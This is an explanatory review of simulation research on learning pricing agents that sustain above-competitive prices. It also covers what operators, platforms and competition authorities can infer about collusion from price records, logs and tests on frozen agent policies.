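# What human monitors can detect when learning agents set prices

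## Pricing agents, collusion and the people who watch for it

A pricing agent is a program that sets a seller's prices and adjusts how it sets them based on the results it observes. Hotels and airlines have used pricing software for decades, but most of it follows rules people wrote. A learning agent instead tries prices, records the profit each one brings, and moves towards those that did well. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports that Chen, Mislove and Wilson studied some 1,600 best-selling Amazon products and found that more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. It is harder to say how much of this software learns, because firms rarely disclose what they run. *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a note that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation,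 prepared for the G7 governments, reports that Italy's competition authority found mostly fixed rules and human control when it examined flights between the mainland and Sicily and Sardinia.

Two learning agents, each set only to raise its own seller's profit, may end up holding prices above the competitive level even though nobody told them to and the sellers never communicated. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes how this would look from inside a firm. Two competing booksellers adopt learning software at about the same time, neither knowing that the other has done so. Each manager sees profits dip a little at first. Later, prices and profits rise, and both managers conclude that the software works and keep it. Neither could explain the prices. Customers now pay more than they did, and the managers can't tell from the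 profit figures whether profits rose because the two programs coordinated or because the software was a good purchase.

A monitor is anyone who tries to tell from evidence whether agents are coordinating. It may be the operator (the firm that runs an agent and holds its logs), a platform that hosts many sellers, or a competition authority. These monitors see different evidence and need different levels of proof. An operator may only want to know whether there is cause for concern, while an authority may have to persuade a court.

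### The standard simulated market

Much of the controlled evidence comes from one small simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues used and later researchers have largely kept. Researchers choose the demand and cost figures in a simulation, so they can compute the competitive price exactly, which they cannot do in a real market.

Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. In each period both choose a price at the same moment, neither seeing the other's choice until afterwards. Buyers then pick one product or the other, or buy nothing. The next period works the same way, and so on with no fixed end. Under the logit formula, a common way to model choices between competing options, seller 1's share of the buyers is

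q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / ( e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of each product and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. When it is small, the cheaper product takes nearly all of the sales. If each unit costs c to supply, the seller's profit for the period is

π₁ = (p₁ − c) × q₁

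The usual values are a = 2, c = 1, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0.

The Nash price is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price for one period. A seller considering a small increase has to weigh a better margin on the buyers who stay against the loss of those who leave, some to the rival and some to no purchase at all. With this demand formula the two effects balance when

p − c = μ / (1 − q)

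and two identical sellers both satisfy the condition at a price of about 1.473. Each then serves 47% of buyers and earns about 0.223 per period. This price is well above the cost of 1, so "competitive" does not mean selling at cost. The products differ, and each seller has some customers who would rather pay a little extra than switch.

The monopoly price maximises the two sellers' joint profit. A single owner of both products loses profit when buyers stop buying altogether, but not when they switch from one product to the other. The condition becomes p − c = μ / (1 − 2q), which holds at a price of about 1.925. Each product then sells to about 36% of buyers and earns a profit of 0.337.

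Both sellers would be better off at 1.925 than at 1.473, but in a market that lasted one period, neither would keep its price at 1.925. If one seller cut its price to about 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.925, it would earn 0.41 and the other 0.20. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause, and much of the research on pricing agents is about why the temptation to undercut does not bring such prices down.

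To express how far an outcome lies between the two benchmarks, researchers use a collusion index. On prices it is

(observed price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

so that 0 marks the Nash price and 1 the monopoly price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in this market, and the average price came out at about 1.775. That is 0.302 above the Nash price, out of a total gap of 0.452, which gives an index of about 0.67.

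Calvano and colleagues instead compute the index with profit in place of price in every term, which gives higher values. At a price of 1.775 each seller earns about 0.322, which is 0.87 of the way from the Nash profit to the monopoly profit. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) point out in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* that the price midway between the benchmarks scores 0.5 on prices but about 0.70 on profits. The scores differ because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and barely at all near the monopoly price, where each further increase drives away nearly enough buyers to cancel the gain. An index of 0.7 can therefore describe two quite different prices, so anyone comparing studies has to check which version each one uses.

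Both versions need the Nash and monopoly benchmarks, which depend on demand and cost. Outside a simulation, a monitor has to estimate them. Eschenbaum and Meylahn think an auditor will probably have neither benchmark available.

### How a Q-learning agent arrives at a price

The agents in many of these simulations use Q-learning, a method that Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in a stable environment. Commercial pricing systems may well be more elaborate. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because a few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning, describe it completely.

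The agent keeps a table in which each row is a situation and each column is a price it could charge. In the standard set-up there are 15 possible prices, evenly spaced from about 1.43 to 1.97, and the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last period. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds a running estimate of what the agent will earn from now on if it charges that price in that situation and chooses well afterwards. Later profits count for less, according to the discount factor δ. At the usual value of 0.95, a profit one period away counts for 95% of the same profit today.

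In each period the agent finds the row for last period's prices, charges a price and observes its profit π. The two new prices tell it which row comes next. It then revises the one cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (π + δ × best value in the next row)

The learning rate α, often 0.15, is the weight on the latest experience. If the cell holds 6.00, the agent earns 0.32, and the best value in the next row is 6.20, the new estimate is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.21. The update moves the cell 15% of the way there, to about 6.03, and leaves every other cell unchanged.

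The agent sometimes picks a price at random, because it would learn very little about the other prices if it always charged the one with the highest value in its row. The chance of a random pick starts at 1 and falls to e^(−βt) after t periods. With β at 0.000004, a common setting, the agent still picks at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2% of the time after a million. Over the whole run, each cell gets roughly 20 visits from random picks alone. This makes training slow, typically taking hundreds of thousands of periods. A firm would presumably want to do most of it offline, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso assume that the firm trains its policy before using it in a real market.

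The agent starts with no information about demand and no indication that its rival is also learning. But the rival's last price is part of each row's label, so the table can hold one price for when both sellers charged 1.775 last time and a lower one for when the rival dropped to 1.5. The agent can therefore learn to react to a price cut without anyone having written a rule for it.

A learning agent alone in a stable environment will reach the best possible policy, given enough exploration. When two agents learn in the same market, each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing, and no general theorem establishes whether the pair will settle down, or at what price. Researchers have to run the simulation to find out. Calvano and colleagues did so and found that nearly all their pairs settled, mostly above the Nash price. Once a pair has settled, the researcher can switch off both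 learning and random picks. Each agent then follows a fixed policy, which in this market is a list with one price for each of the 225 situations.

### Tacit collusion, explicit collusion and the law

Economists distinguish collusion from high prices alone. Harrington defines it as firms using strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. A simple example is the rule "charge the high price until someone undercuts it, then charge the competitive price forever". If both sellers in the standard market follow this rule at the monopoly price, a seller that undercuts gains about 0.07 once and loses about 0.11 in every later period. A seller that gives even moderate weight to the future will therefore keep to the high price. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at a discount factor of about 0.4, far below the 0.95 in the usual set-up. An agent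 that sees only last period's prices can follow the rule by charging the high price if both sellers did so last period and the competitive price otherwise.

Explicit collusion is coordination that rests on an agreement or communication between competitors, such as sellers agreeing over dinner to keep prices high. In tacit collusion, sellers coordinate on high prices without agreeing or communicating, and the prices stay high because of how the sellers expect one another to react. Both kinds can lead to exactly the same prices and harm to customers, but competition law in most places treats them very differently.

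In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, which the courts read as a ban on agreements. Whoever brings a case needs evidence that tends to exclude independent action. Harrington finds that successful cases have almost always included some overt act of communication. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", a looser category for coordination that falls short of an agreement. Firms there may still adapt to their competitors' actual or expected behaviour, provided each decides for itself. According to the OECD note, parallel behaviour without any agreement or contact generally doesn't break antitrust law in G7 countries.

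Judges drew the line there partly because they saw no workable remedy for parallel pricing. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, called it undesirable, but a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its rivals will react. It is also hard to prove why prices moved together. If one petrol station raises its price and the station opposite follows, wholesale petrol may have become more expensive for both, or the first increase may have been an invitation to collude and the second an acceptance. Harrington argues that courts look for communication largely because they cannot observe managers' reasoning to find out which. A program is different, at least in principle, because an outsider with the right access could examine its pricing rule directly.

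Agents that reached high prices by trial and error have given each other no assurances, and Harrington concludes that their collusion is lawful under Section 1 as the courts now read it. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, describes a similar gap in Article 101. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, disagrees that the gap exists, arguing that the assumptions which justify tolerating tacit collusion between companies do not hold for algorithms, and that US law can already reach algorithmic collusion. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, the US Department of Justice, however, still judges algorithmic pricing by the traditional Section 1 principles, which require the government to prove an agreement.

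A monitor may therefore need to establish a cause as well as a price. Agents in the standard market could charge 1.775 because their operators secretly agreed on it, because each agent would answer a price cut with its own, or because they learned badly and never discovered that undercutting is profitable. In real markets, the cause could also be something more ordinary, such as a rise in costs or a legal minimum price. How many of these causes a monitor must tell apart depends on its purpose. An operator that finds its own agent punishing price cuts may want to stop it, whether or not it is illegal. A government deciding whether to change the law needs to know how often tacit collusion happens, which it cannot learn by counting illegal agreements.

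### Four levels of access

Eschenbaum and Meylahn distinguish three levels of access for an authority. At the first it has only a price history, at the second it can query a firm's frozen policy, and at the third it has the full code and training data. Access to the operator's own logs is a further level, which matters a good deal for monitoring inside firms.

Almost anyone can collect public price records. Calvano and colleagues note that Amazon lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. The UK's competition authority lists scraping websites and enlisting consumers as digital "mystery shoppers" among the techniques for cases where it has no access to a firm's systems. A price record usually doesn't include sales or costs. It also shows only how an agent responded to prices that actually occurred, so if neither seller cut its price while someone was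 collecting the data, the record holds no evidence of how either would have responded to a cut by its rival.

The operator's own logs can hold much more: costs, sales, the information the agent had when it chose each price, and the prices it tried and dropped. Normally only the operator, and perhaps the software vendor, has these logs. They also cover only one side of the market. The operator can see what a rival charges but not the rival's costs or sales, and may not know whether the rival uses a learning agent.

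Querying a frozen policy means giving the agent a situation and noting the price it returns, including for situations that have never come up in the market. Researchers can do this freely with agents they trained themselves, and an operator can do it with its own agent if the system allows a snapshot. An authority would need a disclosure rule or a sandbox in which the firm makes the agent available for testing. To see how two agents react to each other, it would need both policies. Querying every situation in the standard market is easy, since there are only 225 per agent, but with two periods of memory instead of one there are 50,625. Eschenbaum and Meylahn add that the authority would have to verify that the policy it queried is the one the firm actually uses. A deployed agent may also keep learning after the snapshot, or respond to data that the authority does not have.

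Competition authorities and courts have the power to demand code, data and documents, and litigants in some countries can get such material through a court. Authorities sometimes need a court order too. Canada's Competition Bureau obtained one for information about a service that gives pricing guidance to petrol stations. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) separates audit techniques that need access to the algorithm or its data from those that do not. Authorities can use their power to carry out the first kind, by running the software on test inputs, reading the code, or analysing the inputs and outputs it recorded. They can also read messages between the people who bought and configured the software, where an agreement would be most likely to show.

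Code alone may reveal less than an investigator would expect. A Q-learning agent's program contains the update rule and the exploration schedule, but no instruction to keep prices high. An investigator would also need the trained table, or enough data and time to train the agent again. Compulsory powers are also slow and intrusive, so an authority normally wants reason to suspect a particular market before it uses them. At that stage, prices are often the only evidence it has.

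## What price records show in simulated markets

Simulations are useful for testing how much a monitor can learn from prices alone, because the researcher knows what produced them. If agents that punish price cuts left different price records from agents that had merely learned badly, a monitor might be able to tell them apart using only those records.

### Agents that respond to price cuts

Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of agents in the standard market for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate. They stopped a run once neither agent's preferred price had changed, in any of the 225 situations, for 100,000 periods. Average profits ended up between 70% and 90% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, depending on the combination.

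In one combination examined closely, the collusion index on profits averaged 0.85, and prices settled into several patterns. Both agents charged the same constant price in 28% of runs, and each kept to a different constant price in another 37%. Prices alternated in a two-period cycle in 24% of runs and followed a longer cycle in 12%. Profits were nearly the same in every pattern except the longer cycles, where the index fell to 0.79. The agents and the market were identical in every run, so the differences came only from chance events during training. A monitor looking for matching, unchanging prices would have missed nearly three-quarters of the runs.

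Calvano and colleagues do not treat high prices as proof of collusion. They cite a simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) in which agents that had no memory and ignored future profits restricted output even more than far-sighted agents did, which raised prices. An agent without memory cannot punish a rival, so those agents had probably just failed to find the best strategy.

To check their own agents, they used an impulse-response test. Once a pair had settled, they forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, then let both agents follow the policies they had learned. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival charged about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the cut. The agent that had cut its price also charged a low price in that period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods.

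Calvano and colleagues found that the forced price cut lowered the agent's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%. From a shared price of 1.775, the most profitable one-period cut is to about 1.60, which raises that period's profit from 0.32 to 0.35. If both agents then charge 1.54, each earns 0.25, so the agent that cut its price loses more than twice as much in the next period alone as it gained from the cut.

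They read the drop as punishment and the climb as a return to cooperation. One reason is that after a small cut both prices fell further, below the cut itself, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point should move straight up. Agents also priced close to the competitive level when punishment could not work. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit index fell to 0.16, and agents without memory ended up only slightly above the Nash level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, among others, have since disputed the punishment reading after testing trained agents with learning switched off.

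Even if two agents have learned to punish price cuts, their price record would not show it once they settle, because a pair that would ignore a cut can leave the same constant prices. The record is more informative while the agents are still exploring. Late in training, they pick random prices rarely enough that prices often have time to recover in between, so someone with the complete record from that stage could look for drops and recoveries. But the agents' policies are still changing then, and an outsider doesn't know which price changes were random.

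Prices also stayed high when the market changed. The profit index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, and random shifts in demand that the agents could not observe lowered it from 0.85 to between 0.70 and 0.80. Klein (2021) had sellers take turns setting prices instead of setting them simultaneously. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, prices still rose above the competitive level, though the outcome depended on how finely Klein divided the price range. Turn-taking should help a monitor a little, since each new price is a response to a rival's price that is still in force.

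### Agents that misjudge the prices they rarely charge

An agent may also keep its price high because its estimates for lower prices are out of date. Suppose two agents in the standard market have no memory of past prices and count only the current period's profit. Both charge 1.775 and earn 0.322. One of them last charged 1.60 when its rival did too, and earned 0.27, so it ranks 1.60 below 1.775. Against a rival at 1.775, a price of 1.60 would earn 0.35, but the agent revises its estimate for a price only when it charges that price. With a learning rate of 0.15, it would have to try 1.60 six times, while its rival stayed at 1.775, before the estimate rose above 0.322.

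Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) compared this kind of learning with a version in which agents revise their estimates for every price in every period, including the prices they did not charge. An agent needs some knowledge of demand to work out what those other prices would have earned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that this change brought prices down to the competitive level for agents that count only current profit. These agents' high prices had come from a failure to evaluate the alternatives rather than from any strategy.

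Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analyzed what happens when two agents both have this weakness. In their simplest case, two players each have $2 and choose whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g at 1.8, each gets $3.60 if both contribute and $2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money pays more whatever the other player does, just as undercutting pays more in a single period of a pricing game. Both players are Q-learning agents with no memory of past play.

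While both agents contribute, each one's estimate for contributing stays high because its partner also contributes. Now and then an agent randomly keeps its money and earns $3.80, which raises its estimate for keeping, and eventually it switches. Its partner now does better by keeping too, and soon follows. Each then earns only $2, so the estimate for keeping falls. The estimate for contributing barely changes from when both contributed, because the agents now rarely try it. Once the estimate for keeping drops below the estimate for contributing, both agents go back to contributing at almost the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two agents' errors spontaneous coupling.

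They analysed a smoothed version of the learning process in which both agents start with the same estimates. If ε is the chance of a random choice, cooperation can last only when

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

which allows random choices up to 67% of the time when g is 1.8, but only up to 18% when g is 1.2. Even below the limit, some starting estimates lead to permanent defection. Where cooperation lasts, the agents cooperate at least half the time. For agents that explore at different rates, *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) turns to numerical simulation.

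In a pricing market, coupling would produce long stretches of high prices broken by short, irregular spells in which both prices fall and then recover. These agents cannot retaliate, because they keep no record of what the other did, but to an outsider the pattern looks a lot like a price war that ends in renewed cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza also prove that coupling can sustain the high prices in the market that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied. They cite a related result by Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) on bandit algorithms, a simpler kind of learner whose logs can mislead even the firm that runs it.

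### Agents that ignore their rivals

Some pricing software never looks at competitors' prices. It estimates how the firm's own sales respond to the firm's own price and picks the price that should earn the most. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers that all work this way. In one of their examples, a seller's expected sales are

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

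and costs are zero. The Nash price is then 1.56, and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.08. Each seller fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that is best according to that line, and adds a small random change so that it keeps learning.

The fitted line is wrong if the two sellers' prices happen to have moved together. Suppose that whenever one seller raised its price by 0.10, its rival's price also rose by 0.10. Sales fell by 0.06, because the rival's increase won back 0.04 of the 0.10 lost. The seller's software attributes the whole change to its own price, estimates that buyers are less sensitive to price than they really are, and charges more. If r is the average rise in the rival's price for each unit rise in the seller's own, and r is the same for both sellers, Wu and Zeevi's condition for long-run prices becomes

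price = 2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4r)

The price is the Nash price of 1.56 when r is 0 and the joint-revenue price of 2.08 when r is 1. If prices have tended to move in opposite directions, r is negative and the sellers end up charging less than the Nash price.

When sellers' random price changes fade over time, early chance movements largely determine where prices settle. In three runs that Wu and Zeevi show with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, another near the joint-revenue price and the third in between. Most runs settled above the Nash price when both sellers reduced their exploration at the same rate, but prices clustered around the Nash price when one seller explored much more than the other. Wu and Zeevi prove that, under certain conditions, prices converge to the Nash price if all sellers keep making random changes of a constant size. In their simulations, prices also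 converged well outside those conditions. Sellers that include rivals' prices in their estimates also reach the Nash price, and they earn more than competitors that don't. Wu and Zeevi therefore describe the high prices as failures to learn.

The record of such a market would show random price changes that shrink as prices settle. Early on, the sellers' prices might also often move in the same direction, which an investigator could easily take for coordination. This joint movement does push prices up, but only by distorting both sellers' estimates. If one seller later cut its price, the other would not respond immediately, since its software uses only its own prices and sales. Its estimates would change slowly, because the cut would add only a few periods of weak sales to a long history.

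### Faster learners

The training times in these simulations raise a practical doubt, because a million periods is 114 years if prices change hourly. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a method that uses one neural network to estimate what each price is worth and another to choose prices. A Q-learning agent revises one cell of its table at a time, whereas a network also revises its estimates for nearby prices. Frick trained 100 pairs of agents in the standard market for 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices.

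The index on profits averaged about 0.30, with individual runs between 0.10 and 0.60. Frick then switched off learning and random choices and forced each agent in turn to make the most profitable one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. That share overstates the evidence for punishment, because it was 41% at 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level. Near that level a cut gains almost nothing, so it can be unprofitable even if the rival doesn't punish it. The price paths are better evidence, because in the runs where the cut was unprofitable, the rival lowered its price for about one period and then both agents raised their prices again together. When a cut was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

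Frick also mentions experiments with proximal policy optimisation, another widely used learning method. Those agents pushed the profit index above 0.8 within about 5,000 periods, or roughly seven months of hourly prices. They charged high prices whatever the rival did and never punished it. These were the fastest and largest price increases in Frick's work, yet a competitor could have exploited the agents by undercutting them.

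Profits in Frick's main simulations first fell towards the Nash level and then rose, as they did for Calvano and colleagues and in Harrington's example of two booksellers. A dip followed by a long climb might therefore suggest that sellers have started using learning agents, but it would not explain why prices ended up high. In one pair Frick examined in detail, prices recovered after a small cut, but a larger cut moved both agents permanently to a price near the Nash level. A monitor who saw that drop might well conclude that a cartel had collapsed or that competition had returned, even though both agents were still following the same policies.

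### Sellers that change prices at different times

In most of these simulations, both sellers set prices at the same moment, which few real markets require. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let each agent change its price at random times. When one agent changes its price, the other does so at the same moment with probability q.

For agents without memory, high prices depended on the agents changing prices together. At q = 0, the profit index was no higher than competitive pricing could produce on the same grid of prices. Coupling breaks down because the agents can no longer return to high prices together. When one raises its price, its rival is still charging the low price, so the high price earns little and the agent drops it. Conjeaud and colleagues showed this by training a pair with simultaneous updates and then switching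 to independent ones. The agents stopped alternating between high and low prices and charged low prices most of the time.

Agents that took account of their rival's prices behaved differently, and their behavior depended on what they could observe. If each agent saw the rival's current price, prices stayed high even at q = 0. If it saw only the rival's average price since its own last update, prices stayed high only when simultaneous changes were frequent. To detect punishment, the researchers forced price cuts, recorded the agents' reactions, and used a clustering program to try to separate these reactions from those of untrained agents. The program succeeded at every value of q for agents that saw current prices. The researchers ran only ten pairs of agents at each setting, so the exact levels are less certain than the contrast between the two kinds of information.

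A monitor can look for synchronized price changes in an ordinary price record if it includes the time of each change. If two sellers change prices at unrelated times and prices stay high, coupling between memoryless agents is an unlikely explanation. Synchronized changes are weaker evidence of such coupling, because sellers may also change prices together when each one's software reacts to the other's changes, when the same surge in customers reaches both, or when the law requires it. Western Australia, for example, requires petrol stations to update their prices simultaneously once a day.

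### Demand that rises and falls

Real prices also move with demand, so a monitor has to decide what collusion would look like as demand changes. In the classic model of Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), undercutting is most tempting when demand is high, because there are more sales to take. Very patient sellers can still hold the monopoly price at all levels of demand, so prices rise with demand. Less patient sellers have to lower their prices when demand is high to make undercutting less attractive, and their prices may then be lower than when demand is low.

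Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, simulated Q-learning agents that sell identical products and see whether demand is high or low before setting a price. The monopoly price is 3 when demand is low and 5 when it is high. The competitive price is 0 in both cases, or 0.5 if both sellers stop one step above it on the price grid. Ye ran 1,000 pairs of agents for each discount factor and grouped the prices they settled on by how those prices changed with demand.

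| Discount factor | Pattern | Share of runs | Average price, low demand | Average price, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Rigid: one price for both sellers at all times | 49% | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| 0.96 | Procyclical: higher when demand is high | 28% | 2.11 | 2.96 |
| 0.76 | Countercyclical: lower when demand is high | 49% | 2.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.76 | Rigid | 24% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Rigid pricing was the most common outcome among patient agents, although theory predicts that they will price procyclically. Ye suggests that this is because the agents remember last period's prices but not last period's demand, so they treat the same pair of prices as one situation whether demand was high or low. Agents that have settled on rigid prices are always in the same situation. Procyclical pricing requires them to move between different pairs of prices, which is a more complicated pattern to learn by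 trial and error. When Ye let the agents remember the previous level of demand as well, procyclical pricing appeared in 57% of runs and the simple rigid pattern in only 2%. The pattern of prices therefore depended on a design choice that no outsider could see.

Ye also forced price cuts. Among patient agents with rigid prices, the smallest possible cut was profitable 17% of the time when demand was low and 31% when it was high, and on average it lost money in both cases. Prices fell, stayed low for several periods and then jumped back, without the gradual climb that Calvano and colleagues saw. Under countercyclical pricing, a cut was profitable about 55% of the time, so the pattern that theory associates with careful collusion appeared without an effective punishment. Countercyclical pricing also required both agents to observe demand. When only one did, its low prices during high demand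 set off price wars, and both sellers ended up charging low prices throughout.

### Which patterns separate the mechanisms

Even a monitor who knows the Nash and monopoly prices can learn little from the price level about which of these mechanisms produced it. Agents that punish price cuts can hold prices well above the Nash level, but so can agents with stale estimates or agents that ignore their rivals. Agents that chose every price at random from the standard grid would average 0.5 on the price index, because the grid is centred midway between the Nash and monopoly prices.

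A flat price doesn't show whether a market is competitive either. Ye's rigid prices were equally flat at 2.66, close to the low-demand monopoly price, and at 0.67, close to the competitive price. Some statistical screens for real markets test for unusually stable prices, and they would give the same result for both.

A fall in both prices followed by a recovery is more informative, but both punishment and coupling can produce it. The timing within each episode may help distinguish them. In the standard market, each agent sees its rival's last price, so a punishing agent responds in the next period. A memoryless agent follows only after its own estimates have shifted, which takes a varying number of periods. Many episodes with the same short delay would give a monitor reason to think the agents were reacting to each other's prices. The monitor would still have to rule out a change in demand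 or costs that affected both sellers, and would not know whether the reaction made price cuts unprofitable.

The clearest evidence in a price record might be a price cut that gets no response. If one seller undercuts its rival by a wide margin for several periods and the rival's price doesn't change, the rival is probably not punishing cuts of that size. This pattern would be consistent with stale estimates, software that ignores rivals, or the unconditional high prices that Frick saw. A monitor has to wait for such a cut, which may never come in a settled market, but an operator could make one itself at the cost of some profit.

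This evidence all comes from simulations in which the researchers already knew how the agents learned. They did not ask people to pick out the colluding pairs from unlabelled price records, so the studies don't measure how often a human monitor would be right.

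## Tests on trained agents with learning switched off

Once a pair of agents in the standard market has settled, its price record may show the same two prices in every period. A monitor that can query both frozen policies can start from any of the other 224 situations, look up what each agent would charge next, and trace the prices that follow, without waiting for a price cut in the market.

With learning and random picks switched off, a given situation always leads to the same next one. There are only 225 situations, so every path eventually repeats. An attractor is the pair or cycle of prices where a path ends up. The situations that lead to an attractor make up its basin.

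### Forcing prices up as well as down

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used this kind of access to test whether the price drop and recovery that Calvano and colleagues found is punishment. They trained each of their 1,024 pairs for two million periods, froze the policies and repeated the forced one-period price cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average. In 1,006 pairs (98.2%), both agents returned to their earlier prices, after an average of 4.7 periods.

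They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price to about 1.51, and prices recovered much as they had before. Epivent and Lambin (2024) had already reported in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* that price rises also set off price wars. They also found that some agents settle on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome and penalise departures from them.

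A human cartel would be unlikely to punish a member for charging too much, but some textbook strategies would. Under a grim trigger, sellers charge the competitive price forever after any departure from the agreed price, upwards or downwards. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Algorithmic collusion*, in reply to Epivent and Lambin, although they too find the agents' response to price rises puzzling. That response makes the agents look less like a human cartel, but it doesn't rule out punishment.

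Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also listed every attractor of every pair. In 914 pairs (89.3%), there was only one attractor, and all 225 situations led to it. Such a pair returns to the same prices after any disturbance, so its recovery after a price cut is not evidence that the agents were responding to the cut itself.

To see how much of this came from training, they filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random values and ran the same test on them.

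| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Average share of situations in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Forced changes followed by an exact return | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns that ended above 0.3 on the price index | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Agents that had learned nothing still returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time. A return is only about 1.4 times as likely with a trained pair as with a random one, so it is weak evidence of learned behavior. Training made the return faster and more likely to end at high prices.

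Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat the single attractor as the pivotal finding of their audit. It undermines the recovery as evidence of punishment, but it isn't evidence against punishment, because sellers that punish briefly and then forgive also have to return to the high price from wherever they are. Eschenbaum and Meylahn studied a pricing game small enough that they could list every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither seller could do better by switching strategies. In all the fully collusive equilibria, every situation led to a single attractor.

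### Looking for a punishing rule

If an agent had learned to punish, its table should contain a rule for punishing, and the agent should also follow it against other opponents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each of their 2,048 agents with a scripted grim-trigger opponent that started at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it and set off permanent punishment, and these agents never went back to cooperating. The price index averaged 0.155 against nine scripted opponents, and reached only 0.22 even against an opponent that always charged the monopoly price.

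The tables showed no clear rule, and the learned responses looked closer to noise. With an agent's own last price held at its usual level, a punishing rule would set low prices wherever the rival's last price was below some threshold. The rank correlation between the learned responses and the most profitable one-period responses averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents.

The table is large enough to hold a punishing rule, as the researchers showed by writing two by hand in the same format. The first charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and otherwise cooperates. The second starts punishing in the same way but never stops, because it uses its own last price as a record of whether punishment has begun. Against a scripted rival that cut its price for five periods, the first rule punished for exactly five periods and the second punished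 permanently.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, provide some evidence that agents can find a punishing rule by trial and error instead of being given one, at least in a much smaller market. They let two Q-learning agents choose only between the Nash price and the monopoly price, which leaves 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check them all. About 43% of their runs ended in an equilibrium with a punishing rule. In most of these, the sellers punished for one period and then returned to the monopoly price. More than half of all runs ended in no equilibrium. Yet, averaged across all runs, both sellers charged the monopoly price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices occurred without a collusive equilibrium.

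With 15 prices, an agent has far more situations to learn about. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say the tables are noisy because the agents keep visiting the same few situations as random picks become rare, so the entries for all the others keep their starting values or reflect only a handful of visits. If that is right, a finer price grid should weaken coordination, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more situations. They kept training at two million periods and found that the average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

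The results for the finest grids may reflect a lack of learning more than weaker coordination. With 200 prices, each table has eight million cells, and an agent can visit at most a quarter of them in two million periods. In the standard set-up, an agent's starting estimates are based on a rival that picks prices at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against such a rival is about 1.583, which is 0.24 on the price index. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the same starting values, agents on the finest grids would have ended up at roughly this price without learning anything. This would also explain why the pairs hardly differed from one another on those grids.

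### Pairing agents with strangers

Rematching pairs an agent with a partner it did not train with, to test whether it can coordinate with new partners or only with the one it trained with. Calvano and colleagues had tried this with learning still on. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered as the agents learned to coordinate with their new partners.

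In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) switched learning off before testing their agents, because a firm would normally train its agent offline and then use it against rivals it had not trained with. They used a version of the standard market with 20 prices. Collusion consistently broke down, and the agents mostly played as they would in a one-period market. The researchers call this overfitting, because each agent had adapted to the behavior of one particular rival.

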